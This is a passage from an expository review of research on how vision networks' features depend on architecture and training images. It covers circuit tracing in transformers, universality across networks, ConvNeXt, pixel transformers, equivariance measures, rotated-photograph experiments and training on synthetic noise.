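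The general method has performed well in tests. On 1,500 ImageNet photographs, the circuits it found for the supervised transformer's classifications recovered an average of 94.1% of the relevant output, compared with 30.2% for randomly chosen features. Disabling features in these circuits reduced the activity of later features by an average of 54.5%, compared with 35.6% in random circuits. But these tests were of circuits for whole classes. The curve circuit is a single example, and it has no supporting evidence like the hand-built copy that backed up the account of InceptionV1.

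*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) looks for the connections that a transformer needs to recognise a given class. The method replaces the object in a photograph with plausible background, then tests which connections must carry information from the original photograph to preserve the prediction. The resulting circuits are up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods, but each node is an entire attention head or feed-forward block, which is too large to correspond to a single curve detector.

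Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, come closer to InceptionV1's kind of evidence. A cross-layer transcoder approximates the output of each feed-forward block from sparse features in that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢ W(i → j), for i ≤ j

The weights W connect features to later outputs and stay the same for every image, so researchers could in principle read them much as the Circuits group read convolutional weights. In CLIP models, the approximation typically explained between 89% and 95% of the variance. Chatzoudis and colleagues used it to measure how much whole layers contribute. They found, for instance, that keeping the four most important of twelve layers recovered the original accuracy. Their scores don't show whether a particular curve feature depends on line features. A transcoder also doesn't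 explain attention, which moves information between patches.

Of these methods, only the gradient-based one has traced a path from lines to curves. This result supports the claim that transformers build curves from simpler features, but it is weak evidence that they use the same circuit as InceptionV1.

### What many networks have in common

Researchers have also compared large numbers of networks without looking for particular features. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, studied 19 networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers (which use neither convolution nor attention to combine patches). They broke down each layer's activity into principal components and tried to predict each component from the activity of every other network. The universality of component d is

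U(d) = median(r(d, 1), r(d, 2), …)

where r(d, m) is the correlation between the component's actual values and the values predicted from network m.

Most of the 149,743 components were specific to one network, with scores near zero. A small number, found at every depth, scored close to one. This supports a limited form of universality, in which architectures share a core of dimensions but differ in most of the rest. When Chen and Bonner reduced each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions, its similarity to human visual cortex changed little.

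A universal dimension isn't necessarily a learned feature. Chen and Bonner found that 20 untrained networks of one convolutional design also shared dimensions, because photographs produce regular patterns of activity even in random filters. Those dimensions were much less similar to activity in the human brain than the shared dimensions of trained networks were. The method also kept only each channel's maximum over the image, so it can't detect whether networks share information about position, which is where transformers and InceptionV1 differ most clearly.

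Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 networks, of which 99 were convolutional and 51 were transformers. They showed each one 22,248 photographs of objects and calculated how similar every pair of photographs was in the network's penultimate layer. They then approximated this table of similarities S as

S ≈ W Wᵀ, with no negative numbers in W

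Each of the 50 columns of W is a dimension that gives every photograph a score. One might score animals highly, and another red things. The universality of a dimension is its average similarity to the best-matching dimensions in the other networks, after a correction for chance. The highest universality was 0.54, or 64% of the value from repeated analyses of the same network.

The most universal dimensions mostly represented kinds of objects, while human raters could not interpret 78% of the least universal ones. Interpretable dimensions specific to a few networks tended to reflect visual properties such as colour or texture. The main analysis covers a layer near the output, so it has little bearing on curve detectors, which form much earlier. It therefore does not necessarily contradict the Circuits group's expectation that simple features are the most widely shared.

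Mahner and colleagues tested what makes a network's dimensions universal by comparing groups of networks that differed mainly in one factor. In the table, ω² is roughly the share of variation between networks that the factor explains, and g is the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations.

| What differed | Networks compared | Size of effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
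| Architecture | 64 ImageNet classifiers | ω² = 0.07 | No |
| Visual task | 23 ResNet-50 networks | ω² = 0.60 | Yes |
| Type of self-supervised objective | 10 ResNet-50 networks | g = 1.76 | No |
| Learning from captions, images or both | 9 transformers | ω² = 0.38 | No |
| Smaller or larger version of ImageNet | 12 networks in matched families | g = 0.18 | No |

Mahner and colleagues' conclusion that no single factor accounts for universality is stronger than the evidence supports. The visual task had a large effect in the one group where they could test it well, and several of the other groups were too small to rule out a substantial effect. Even for architecture, the 95% interval for ω² extends from −0.02 to 0.29.

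Convolutional networks and transformers have similar average universality, but this could be true even if each architecture shared features mainly with its own kind. Suppose that two networks of the same kind have an average similarity of a, and two of different kinds have b. Excluding the 12 networks that are neither purely convolutional nor transformers, a convolutional network would average (98a + 51b)/149 and a transformer (50a + 99b)/149. These differ by only 0.32(a − b), so comparing them would shrink a real divide between the architectures to about a third of its size. With equal numbers of each kind, the two averages would be identical, however large the divide. Comparing a with b directly would be more informative. It is somewhat reassuring that removing whole families of models left the ranking of networks largely unchanged.

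The evidence on training images is also limited because nearly all of these networks learned from photographs, whether from ImageNet or from large collections gathered on the web. Switching between these collections made little difference, but they all contain edges, shading and solid objects. Even the most unusual training set in the study consisted of photographs, all of faces, though it did have an effect. Among four networks that differed only in their training images, the one trained on faces had a universality of 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored between 0.102 and 0.106.

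Mahner and colleagues suggest that universal dimensions may reflect the visual world itself. They found that networks with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in the visual cortex of monkeys (r = 0.74). Monkeys also grow up among edges, shading and solid objects, so this result fits the explanation but doesn't rule out the alternatives.

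## What changes when the architecture varies and the images do not?

To isolate the effect of architecture, a researcher would train a convolutional network and a transformer on the same photographs, with the same labels and training recipe, and then compare their features. A common comparison, between an early ResNet and a vision transformer, also varies other things. ResNets originally trained for 90 passes through ImageNet. Vision transformers usually train for longer, with a different optimiser and heavier augmentation, and the ones that clearly beat ResNets were often larger and trained on many more photographs. Any of these differences could explain a difference in features.

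In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) trained an unchanged ResNet-50 with a transformer's training recipe, which included 300 passes over the data, a newer optimiser, and augmentation that blends photographs together or pastes part of one into another. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.1% to 78.8%. Swin-T, a transformer that needs a similar amount of computation, scores 81.3%, so about half of the original gap came from the recipe. The same was true of a larger pair, ResNet-200 and Swin-B.

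### From ResNet to ConvNeXt

Liu and colleagues then kept the recipe fixed and changed the ResNet step by step until it resembled Swin in most respects but had no attention. They called the result ConvNeXt. The table lists the changes they kept. Accuracies after the first row are averages over three training runs, and computation is in billions of operations per image.

| Change | Accuracy (%) | Difference | Computation |
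|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original recipe | 76.13 | | 4.09 |
| Transformer recipe | 78.82 | +2.69 | 4.09 |
| Different number of blocks at each resolution | 79.36 | +0.54 | 4.53 |
| Non-overlapping 4×4 patches at the input | 79.51 | +0.15 | 4.42 |
| Depthwise convolution | 78.28 | −1.23 | 2.35 |
| More channels | 80.50 | +2.22 | 5.27 |
| Blocks that widen in the middle | 80.64 | +0.14 | 4.64 |
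| Depthwise layer moved to the start of the block | 79.92 | −0.72 | 4.07 |
| 7×7 filters instead of 3×3 | 80.57 | +0.65 | 4.15 |
| Smoother activation function | 80.62 | +0.05 | 4.15 |
| Fewer activation functions | 81.27 | +0.65 | 4.15 |
| Fewer normalisation layers | 81.41 | +0.14 | 4.15 |
| Layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation | 81.47 | +0.06 | 4.46 |
| Separate layers for shrinking the grid | 81.97 | +0.50 | 4.49 |

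The recipe accounts for 2.69 of the 5.84 points gained, and the changes in design account for the other 3.15. Little of that 3.15 came from how the network handles space. Larger filters added 0.65 points, which only made up for the loss from moving the depthwise layer, though together the two changes cut computation by about a tenth. Filters larger than 7×7 brought no further gain. The patch step made no clear difference, since its effect of 0.15 points is less than the standard deviation between runs. Adding channels helped most, but it more than doubled the computation.

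The gain from each change depends on the changes made before it and on the size of the network. Layer normalisation slightly improved the nearly finished ConvNeXt, whereas earlier work had found that it made the original ResNet worse. Making each block wider in the middle added 0.79 points in the larger network but only 0.14 in the smaller one. The table shows one sequence of changes from ResNet to ConvNeXt, and a different order could have had quite different effects.

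ConvNeXt shows that a network doesn't need attention to match Swin's accuracy. But Swin has some of convolution's inductive bias, because its attention works within small windows and its grid shrinks in stages, as a ResNet's does. Liu and colleagues therefore built versions of ConvNeXt that keep a 14×14 grid throughout, like a plain vision transformer. In three sizes, these scored 79.7%, 82.0% and 82.6%, compared with 79.8%, 81.8% and 82.6% for the corresponding transformers. The transformers' scores came from other papers with their own training recipes, so the comparison is close but not exact.

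### Why the circuits could still differ

Networks with equal accuracy do not necessarily have the same features. Chowers and Weiss's networks with random first-layer filters were nearly as accurate as fully trained ones. ConvNeXt's design also gives a specific reason to expect different circuits, even if the features are the same.

In an ordinary convolutional layer, every pair of channels has its own spatial pattern of weights, W(u, a → b), where u is the position within the filter. A depthwise convolution instead applies one filter w to each channel separately, and a later layer mixes the channels at each position. If we ignore the normalisation between the two layers, their combined weight is

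W(u, a → b) = w(u, a) · M(a → b)

where M contains the mixing weights. With 96 channels and 7×7 filters, an ordinary layer needs 49 × 96 × 96 = 451,584 weights, whereas the two smaller layers need 49 × 96 + 96 × 96 = 13,920 if the number of channels stays the same. The saving comes with a restriction. M can change the strength and sign of a connection from channel a, but every channel that uses a receives it with the same spatial pattern.

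This restriction affects how a network can build curve detectors. In InceptionV1, a detector for small curves feeds several detectors for large curves, with its weights arranged along a different path for each. A single depthwise layer can't do this with one small-curve channel. It would need several channels that carry the same feature, or several blocks that build the large curve gradually. ConvNeXt could therefore have curve detectors much like InceptionV1's without the same circuit. This inference is based only on the design and would need to be tested on trained weights.

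### Matched networks that behave differently

Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, compared ConvNeXt with a plain vision transformer of nearly the same size (89 and 87 million weights). They used a supervised and a CLIP version of each. The supervised versions were trained on labelled images from ImageNet-21K and then from the smaller ImageNet. The CLIP versions were trained on captioned web images from LAION-400M.

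| Measure | ConvNeXt, supervised | Transformer, supervised | ConvNeXt, CLIP | Transformer, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | 85.5 | 85.5 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| Average score on 19 other datasets | 71.0 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| Accuracy on synthetic images (%) | 32.2 | 29.4 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| Error ratio on difficult photographs | 1.43 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| Calibration error | 0.025 | 0.043 | 0.085 | 0.073 |
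| Accuracy after enlarging 3× (%) | 68.5 | 54.8 | 33.3 | 36.1 |
| Accuracy after shifting 100 pixels (%) | 83.2 | 82.6 | 61.8 | 62.2 |

Accuracy on synthetic images varies most consistently with architecture. ConvNeXt did better with both kinds of training, and in six of seven comparisons once Vishniakov and colleagues included smaller and larger models. The error ratio varies with the kind of training instead. This ratio is a model's error rate on photographs with a particular difficulty, such as an unusual pose or a partly hidden object, divided by its error rate on all of ImageNet. The CLIP models have lower ratios but can still make more mistakes. The CLIP ConvNeXt is wrong on 33.7% of ImageNet overall, so its ratio of 1.23 corresponds to an error rate of about 41% on the difficult photographs. The supervised ConvNeXt's ratio of 1.43 corresponds to only about 21%.

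Transfer to other datasets depends on the combination of architecture and training method. ConvNeXt's advantage is 3.2 points with supervised training and zero with CLIP. The interaction is therefore also 3.2 points, and the average architecture effect of 1.6 points does not match the effect under either method.

Larger models change some of these results. The base-sized CLIP models had the highest calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. But a larger CLIP ConvNeXt, trained on more images, had an error of 0.017 on ImageNet, compared with 0.029 for the supervised ConvNeXt of the same size. The base-sized CLIP results for enlarged photographs are also unusual. In the larger CLIP models, ConvNeXt lost much less accuracy than the transformer, as it did with supervised training. The transformer relied on shape over texture more than ConvNeXt did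 at every supervised size, but less than ConvNeXt in the larger CLIP models.

This comparison is much fairer than the usual one, but the training recipes still differed, and Vishniakov and colleagues could not control which images the models had seen. For instance, a recipe that crops photographs at more varied sizes could make a network less sensitive to enlargement, whatever its architecture. The contrast between supervised and CLIP training is even harder to interpret because the images changed along with the objective.

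A matched comparison also requires the two networks to learn independently. If a ConvNeXt is trained to imitate a transformer's outputs, a method called distillation, and develops similar features, the similarity could come from the transformer. The result would show that convolution can represent those features, but not that a convolutional network would have learned them from the images alone.

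### How much locality a network needs

Vision models differ in which of convolution's properties they keep. Hybrid models combine convolution with attention, and the original work on vision transformers included one. Swin has no convolution after its patch step but gets similar locality from its attention windows. *An Image Is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024) moves further from convolution by giving a transformer single pixels instead of patches.

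| Design | Grid shrinks in stages | Shared weights across positions | Built-in preference for nearby pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ConvNeXt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swin | Yes | Yes | Yes, from patches and windows |
| ConvNeXt with a constant grid | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plain vision transformer | No | Yes | Only from patches and some position vectors |
| Transformer on single pixels | No | Yes | No |

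The pixel transformer learns a vector for each position, starting from random values, so before training it has no information about which pixels are neighbours. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would only pair each pixel with a different random vector, and attention ignores the order of its inputs. On average, the network should therefore learn equally well from shuffled and unshuffled photographs. If it comes to relate nearby pixels more strongly than distant ones, it must have learned this from the images.

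The pixel transformers were more accurate than transformers with larger patches. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the two sizes that Nguyen and colleagues tested scored 85.1% and 86.4%, while otherwise identical transformers with patches of 2×2 pixels scored 83.6% and 83.7%. On ImageNet at reduced resolution, using single pixels improved accuracy by 0.4 to 1.3 points.

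But the improvement may not come from removing locality. A 32×32 image has 1,024 pixels but only 256 patches of 2×2, so the pixel transformer compared sixteen times as many pairs in attention and used far more computation, even though its architecture was the same. When Nguyen and colleagues fixed the number of inputs instead, single pixels gave the worst accuracy, because the image had to shrink to 14×14 pixels. These results still show that a transformer can classify these images well without built-in locality.

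The image-generation experiment is weaker evidence because a separate network had already compressed each image by a factor of eight in both height and width, so each input to the "locality-free" transformer summarised a region of the image.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested locality in an ordinary transformer with 16×16 patches by swapping pixels, in the same way for every image, before dividing each image into patches. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.8% to 80.5% when about 40% of the pixels were moved, to 77.5% when about 80% were moved, and to 57.6% when almost all were moved. Removing the position vectors reduced accuracy only to 81.2%. The arrangement of pixels within patches is evidently much more important to this network than the arrangement of the patches.

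Shuffling damages more than locality, so this drop need not conflict with the success of the pixel transformer. In an intact photograph, the patch step can use the same weights everywhere because an edge looks much the same in any patch. After shuffling, each patch contains 256 pixels from unrelated places, so weights that suit one patch don't suit the next. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the loss of useful weight sharing explains the larger drop. If so, sharing weights across positions, which every design in the table does, may be more important than locality.

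The amount of data could change these results, because convolution's inductive bias might help when photographs are scarce but become a restriction when they are plentiful. Liu and colleagues found no sign of such a restriction when they trained on about 14 million photographs before the usual 1.2 million. ConvNeXt-B's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 85.8% and Swin-B's from 83.5% to 85.2%, so the convolutional network's small lead grew. This is only weak evidence about plain transformers, since Swin also has built-in locality. The results on CIFAR-100, which has only 60,000 images including those for testing, show that a network with little built-in locality doesn't always fail on a small collection.

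These accuracies don't show whether a pixel transformer has edge or curve detectors, but they make it a particularly useful network in which to look for them. Any preference it has for edges or curves spanning neighbouring pixels could not have come from patches or small filters.

### Invariance before and after training

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, compared a small ResNet with a vision transformer, both before and after training on ImageNet. They measured invariance to a transformation T as

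Inv(T) = (b − d(f(x), f(Tx))) / b

Here f(x) is the vector in the network's second-to-last layer, d is the cosine distance between two vectors, and b is the distance between one random image and the transformed version of another. The score is 1 if the transformation leaves the vector's direction unchanged, and 0 if the transformed image is as far from the original as an unrelated image is. If shifting a photograph moves its vector by 0.1 and unrelated images are 0.5 apart, the score is 0.8.

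After training, both networks were largely invariant to shifts, the transformer slightly more so. Before training, too, the transformer was more invariant than the ResNet. This is surprising because the ResNet averages each channel over the whole grid before the layer that Bouchacourt and colleagues measured. But a shift could still change that average, either because it pushes part of the photograph out of the frame and brings in something else on the other side, or because the ResNet's strides discard positions.

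The untrained ResNet was nevertheless equivariant to shifts, in the sense that a shift changed the vectors of different images in a predictable way. This is expected from the calculation for convolution. Training made the vectors nearly invariant to shifts. It also increased invariance to changes in colour and brightness, left average invariance to enlargement about the same, and reduced invariance to rotation.

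Augmentation made the networks only slightly more invariant to shifts, but it raised accuracy substantially. The ResNet scored 63.5% without augmentation and 69.1% when the training photographs were randomly shifted by up to 30%. A network already fully invariant to shifts should have gained little from the shifted photographs.

Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that the data are the main source of invariance. But their experiment compares trained networks with untrained ones, so the labels and the objective could be responsible as well as the photographs. In a further analysis, which ties the result more closely to ImageNet, they transformed one image from a class and checked whether its vector moved closer to that of another image from the same class. No single transformation helped in every class, but the best one for each class increased similarity by an average of 3.4%. Rotation worked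 best for fabrics such as velvet and wool, which makes sense because fabric has no usual orientation.

Training tended to increase invariance to the transformations that ranked highly in this analysis, as we would expect if the network learns to ignore differences between images of the same class. The evidence is partly circular, though, because the vectors in the analysis came from a trained ResNet and so already reflected what that network had learned to ignore.

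### Equivariance to very small shifts

Bouchacourt and colleagues studied one example of each architecture. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, compared 410 classifiers, including convolutional networks, transformers and MLP-Mixers. Their measure asks how quickly equivariance fails as a transformation begins. Let g(t) shift an image by a small distance t. The Lie derivative of a network f is

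Lf(x) = d/dt [g(t)⁻¹ f(g(t)x)] at t = 0

The derivative Lf(x) measures how fast the result changes when we shift the image slightly, run the network, and shift the output back. For an equivariant network, the derivative is zero. A classifier's final scores have no position, so there is nothing to shift back and the derivative measures invariance. The local equivariance error is the average of ‖Lf(x)‖² over many images, divided by the number of outputs.

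The proof that convolution is equivariant covers shifts by whole pixels. Equivariance can fail for shifts by a fraction of a pixel because of aliasing, in which a grid misrepresents detail too fine for it. For example, on a row of 8 pixels, a wave that repeats 5 times has exactly the same values at those 8 points as one that repeats 3 times and travels in the opposite direction, so if the true wave moves slightly to the right, the pixels show a wave moving to the left.

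A network can create high-frequency detail itself. Setting negative values to zero puts sharp corners in a smooth wave, which adds high frequencies. The resulting aliasing breaks equivariance to shifts of less than a pixel. Transformers also have nonlinear layers, so aliasing affects both architectures.

The Lie derivative can also show where the error arises. For a layer h followed by a layer f,

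L(f ∘ h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df · (Lh)(x)

The second term is the earlier layer's error, amplified or reduced by the later layer's derivative, df. Gruver and colleagues found that downsampling and nonlinear steps caused much of the error in convolutional networks, and that the patch step was the largest single source in transformers.

Across the 410 models, more accurate networks were more equivariant. At the same accuracy, convolutional networks did not differ significantly from the others. Larger models, more training data and better training recipes all reduced equivariance error. A better recipe helped even though much of its benefit came from blending and pasting photographs, which has no obvious connection with shifts. These changes generally helped more than Zhang's method of blurring the grid before discarding values.

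This is strong evidence that trained transformers can be as equivariant as convolutional networks, but comparing models at equal accuracy could hide part of convolution's effect. Suppose convolution makes a network more equivariant, which makes it more accurate. Matching on accuracy pairs the convolutional network with a transformer that became as accurate in some other way, perhaps with more data. The two could be similarly equivariant even though convolution had helped. Training both architectures with the same data, recipe and computation, without selecting them by accuracy, would avoid this problem.

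The equivariance these networks learned was weaker on new photographs than on their training images, and weaker still on medical images. The drop was as large in convolutional networks as in transformers. Built-in weight sharing therefore did not prevent errors in the convolutional networks' final outputs on unfamiliar images, probably because aliasing occurs in the same layers whatever the image.

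Both studies measured outputs at or near the end of the network, whereas most of the Circuits findings concern earlier layers. Two networks' outputs could be equally stable when a dog shifts position in the image, even if one network detects dogs using curves and the other using textures.

### The spatial scale of features

Evarts, Cain and colleagues (2026) examined the features themselves in *Inductive bias influences the spatial scale of biological features learned from images*. They trained four small networks from scratch on the same microscope images of gastruloids, clusters of human stem cells that imitate an early embryo, then did the same with images of simulated tumours. Each network compressed an image into 16 numbers. Identical decoders used these numbers to reconstruct the image and estimate when during growth it was taken. All four networks had between 2.74 and 2.79 million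 weights.

Besides a convolutional network, a transformer and a fully connected network, the study included a Fourier neural operator. This network splits its input into waves, multiplies each one by a learned weight, and adds the results:

y(p) = Σₖ R(k) · X(k) · exp(ik·p)

X(k) is the strength of wave k in the input, and R(k) is the learned weight. Multiplying each wave by its weight is equivalent to convolution with a filter as large as the image. The operator therefore shares weights across positions, as an ordinary convolutional network does, but it is not local. Comparing the two is close to a test of locality alone, although they also differ because the operator's sum favours low frequencies.

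Evarts and colleagues then tested whether they could use the 16 numbers to tell gastruloids with normal chromosomes from those with abnormal ones. They used the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The Fourier operator averaged 0.67 and the convolutional network 0.62, but scores varied so much between training runs that this difference means little. The transformer scored 0.51, probably because it had only about 5,500 training images and no earlier training. Its poor result may also be partly due to depth, since it had a single transformer block and the convolutional network had four layers.

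The convolutional network and the Fourier operator had similar scores but appeared to use different features. Maps of the regions that mattered most to the reconstruction were speckled for the convolutional network and broad for the operator. Evarts and colleagues also altered the most informative components of the compressed representation one at a time and decoded the results. In the convolutional network, this tended to change intricate local patterns, while in the operator it changed large structures arranged around the centre of the cluster.

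The images were the same, so they can't explain this difference. But the evidence is visual, and the operator's maps sometimes highlighted an empty corner of the image, which may be a technical artefact. Measuring the spatial frequencies in the decoded changes would give firmer evidence. Repeating the maps with untrained networks would show whether the operator learned broad features or whether its design makes any such map look broad.

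## What changes when the images vary and the architecture does not?

When Evarts and colleagues kept the images fixed, the architecture appeared to change the spatial scale of a network's features. The reverse experiment keeps the architecture and training recipe fixed and changes the images, which can be as small a change as rotating the photographs.

### Training on rotated photographs

Vertical and horizontal edges are more common in photographs than diagonal ones, and networks trained on photographs tend to represent them more precisely. The cause could be the photographs or the square pixel grid. Rotating the photographs by 90 degrees, as Petrov and colleagues did for weight banding, would not show which, because it would swap vertical edges with horizontal ones and both would still be common.

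Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience*, used smaller angles. They trained VGG-16, a plain convolutional classifier, on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs that were upright, rotated 22.5 degrees anticlockwise, or rotated 45 degrees. They trained four networks for each angle. A soft circular mask hid each picture's straight borders. They also left out the usual random mirroring, since mirroring a photograph rotated 22.5 degrees would move its most common edges to the other side of vertical and horizontal.

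To test the networks, they filtered photographs so that each contained only a narrow range of orientations, and made 48 such images for each of 180 orientations. They then calculated the Fisher information of each unit:

FI(θ) = f′(θ)² / v(θ)

Here f′(θ) is the slope of the unit's average response at orientation θ, and v(θ) is the variance of its responses to different images at that orientation. The value is high if a slight rotation changes the response by much more than it varies anyway. Adding the values for all units in a layer estimates how well the layer can distinguish similar orientations. Henderson and Serences compared the total near the orientations that were common in training with the total at baseline orientations 22.5 degrees clockwise of vertical and horizontal:

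Bias = (FI_common − FI_baseline) / (FI_common + FI_baseline)

Networks trained on upright photographs distinguished orientations best near vertical and horizontal. When the training photographs were rotated by 22.5 or 45 degrees, the orientations that networks distinguished best shifted anticlockwise by the same angle. More units responded most strongly to orientations that were common in training, and those units also tended to respond to a narrower range. From the fifth of VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers onwards, the bias towards common orientations was significantly larger than in untrained networks, except in one layer of the networks trained on photographs rotated by 22.5 degrees.

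This is strong evidence that the photographs cause the preference. All twelve networks had the same pixel grid, so they would all have favoured vertical and horizontal if the grid were the main cause. The grid or another part of the design may still contribute a little, because untrained networks had a weak preference for vertical and horizontal in their later layers. At the deepest layer, the bias of an ordinary pretrained VGG-16 was more than five times that of the untrained networks.

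In the deeper layers, the information peaked a few degrees to either side of the most common orientations and dipped at those orientations. The formula explains why. Suppose a unit's average response to orientation θ, measured from vertical, is a bell curve exp(−θ²/2s²), and the variance of its response is constant. The curve is flat at the top and steepest at θ = ±s, so a unit with s = 5 degrees provides most information 5 degrees to either side of vertical. Many narrowly tuned units centred on vertical would produce the dip there.

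The dip conflicts with one version of the efficient coding hypothesis, which holds that a visual system devotes most resources to what it sees most often. That version predicts no dip, because information about an orientation should be proportional to the square of the orientation's frequency. If vertical edges were 1.5 times as common as edges at the baseline, the information at vertical should be 2.25 times as high, giving a bias of 0.38. Henderson and Serences suggest that a classifier may need to detect common orientations more than to measure them exactly.

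The bias was already pronounced after 50,000 of 400,000 training steps, before accuracy had levelled off. This is compatible with the bias helping the network classify, but timing alone can't establish that it does.

### What this implies for InceptionV1

If InceptionV1's middle layers have more detectors for upright edges than for diagonal ones, the photographs are probably the main reason. We can infer less about the Gabor filters in its first layer. VGG-16's small first-layer filters respond weakly to coarse detail, which made up most of the filtered photographs, so a bias in that layer may have gone undetected. When Henderson and Serences used fine gratings instead, many first-layer units in the pretrained network preferred vertical or horizontal. But that network had learned from upright photographs, so either the photographs or the grid could explain its preference. Showing the same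 gratings to the networks trained on rotated photographs would distinguish the two explanations.

The experiment also doesn't explain why networks have oriented detectors at all. All its networks were convolutional, and all its training images were photographs full of edges. The photographs determined which orientations the networks favoured, but other kinds of image might have produced oriented detectors too.

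The same design could show what causes the gaps between the angles that InceptionV1's curve neurons cover. If the gaps reflect the photographs, training on rotated photographs should rotate the gaps too. If they arose by chance during training, they should fall in different places each time someone retrains the network on the same photographs.

### Learning from noise and fractals

Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, replaced photographs altogether. They trained networks on pictures from simple random processes, including these five:

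- Dead leaves are opaque circles, triangles and rectangles that a program drops at random until they cover the canvas. Shapes partly hide one another, as objects do in a photograph.

- Statistical noise has no objects, but its colours, spatial frequencies and contrasts follow distributions similar to those in photographs.

- Fractals are shapes whose parts resemble the whole at a smaller scale. Baradad and colleagues used FractalDB, a collection by Hirokatsu Kataoka and colleagues, who had found that networks pretrained on fractals learned faster afterwards than networks with random starting weights.

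- Pictures from an untrained generator came from StyleGANv2, a convolutional network that normally learns to produce realistic images. Its weights stayed random, but its filters were wavelets (small patterns that respond to edges and similar local changes), arranged to give the pictures oriented structure.

- Feature visualisations are images that strongly excite units in a network, which in this case had itself learned only from dead leaves.

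The networks learned without labels, through contrastive training, to produce similar vectors for two random crops of the same picture and different vectors for crops of different pictures. Baradad and colleagues then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its outputs to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Photographs therefore influenced the classifier but not the features.

The table gives the results for ResNet50. The last column shows how much of the gap between an untrained network and one trained on ImageNet was closed by training on each collection.

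| Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 4.36 | 0% |
| Dead leaves | 20.00 | 25% |
| Fractals | 23.86 | 31% |
| Feature visualisations | 28.49 | 38% |
| Statistical noise | 35.28 | 49% |
| Untrained generator | 38.12 | 53% |
| Four of these, without fractals | 40.06 | 57% |
| Places (photographs of scenes) | 55.59 | 81% |
| ImageNet photographs | 67.50 | 100% |

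Places is a fairer standard than ImageNet for judging how much photographs matter, because the test images also came from ImageNet. This overlap probably explains much of the ImageNet-trained network's lead over the one trained on Places. The best synthetic mixture produced about 70% of the improvement that Places did. The mixture contained four times as many pictures as any single synthetic collection, but the extra pictures may not have helped much. Generating new pictures throughout training, instead of reusing 1.3 million, raised the untrained generator's score only from 38.12% to 38.94%.

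The training recipe may also explain part of the shortfall. Baradad and colleagues used settings that worked well for ImageNet and did not tune them for noise. Fractals might similarly do better with a different objective, so their score of 23.86% does not set an upper limit on what a network can learn from them.

### Which image statistics mattered

In smaller experiments with a network based on AlexNet, Baradad and colleagues looked for properties that predicted which synthetic collections would work well. Collections whose colours were further from those of photographs gave lower accuracy (r = −0.57). The spectrum, which describes how the strength of the waves in an image falls with their frequency f, followed approximately

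strength ∝ 1/f^α

A spectral exponent α between 1.4 and 1.7 seemed to improve accuracy, but the correlation was weak. Nearly all the collections had exponents within the range found in photographs, so there was too little variation to rule out an effect of the spectrum.

The spectrum contains the same information as the correlations between pairs of pixels, and the sparse-coding experiments suggest that these are not enough to produce edge detectors. The full version of the statistical noise went further. It also controlled how strongly each picture excites wavelets, by drawing the responses c from

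p(c) ∝ exp(−(|c|/α)^β)

where α now sets the scale of the responses. With β = 2 this is a Gaussian distribution. Baradad and colleagues chose values of β between 0.4 and 0.8, which make most responses very small and a few very large. Photographs have the same property, because most of a photograph is smooth and its edges are sparse.

Variety mattered more than realism. Baradad and colleagues represented every image by its features in a trained Inception network. They measured realism by precision, which is roughly the share of synthetic images that fall within the range of the photographs, and variety by recall, which is the share of photographs that fall within the range of the synthetic images. Accuracy rose with recall (r = 0.83, beyond a certain point) but fell with precision (r = −0.67). Rendered scenes from a simulator, for instance, looked realistic but covered only a small part of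 what photographs contain. Among collections with the same recall, greater precision helped slightly (r = 0.22).

These correlations are only a rough guide to causes, because the collections differed in many ways at once. The Inception network used to measure their resemblance to photographs was also trained on photographs, so it may have been most sensitive to the properties that help with ImageNet.

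When a network was trained on dead leaves images made only of upright squares, pictures of what excited its features showed only vertical and horizontal structure. The architecture was the same as in the other experiments, so the lack of diagonal features must have come from the images. Henderson and Serences found a milder form of this bias with photographs.

Baradad and colleagues' pictures of features learned from the other collections showed a variety of complex patterns, rather than noise, in the third and fifth convolutional layers. This suggests that a network doesn't need photographs to develop structured features, although judging such pictures by eye is much less reliable than measuring how each feature responds to edges or curves. Chowers and Weiss's results with random first-layer filters show that accuracy can't replace those measurements either.

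These images also share some statistics with photographs, because the researchers designed them using decades of work on what photographs have in common. The dead leaves images have sharp boundaries, and the generator's pictures came from convolution with edge-like filters, so some of convolution's biases could have entered the training data. The experiments therefore show that a network can learn moderately useful features without images of real objects and scenes, but not whether it needs edges, smoothness or sparse contrasts.

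Dead leaves images would be a good way to test what curve detectors require. One set could contain only squares at random angles and another only circles, with the same distributions of sizes and colours. Both sets would have overlapping shapes and edges at every orientation, but only the circles would have curved boundaries. If networks trained on the squares still developed curve detectors, curves in the training images could not be the cause.

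### Everyday, satellite and cell images

Real images can also differ greatly from ordinary photographs. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) trained the same vision transformer, DINOv3 Large, from scratch on three kinds of image, with 10 million images and the same length of training for each. The model has 24 layers and about 300 million weights, and learns without labels.

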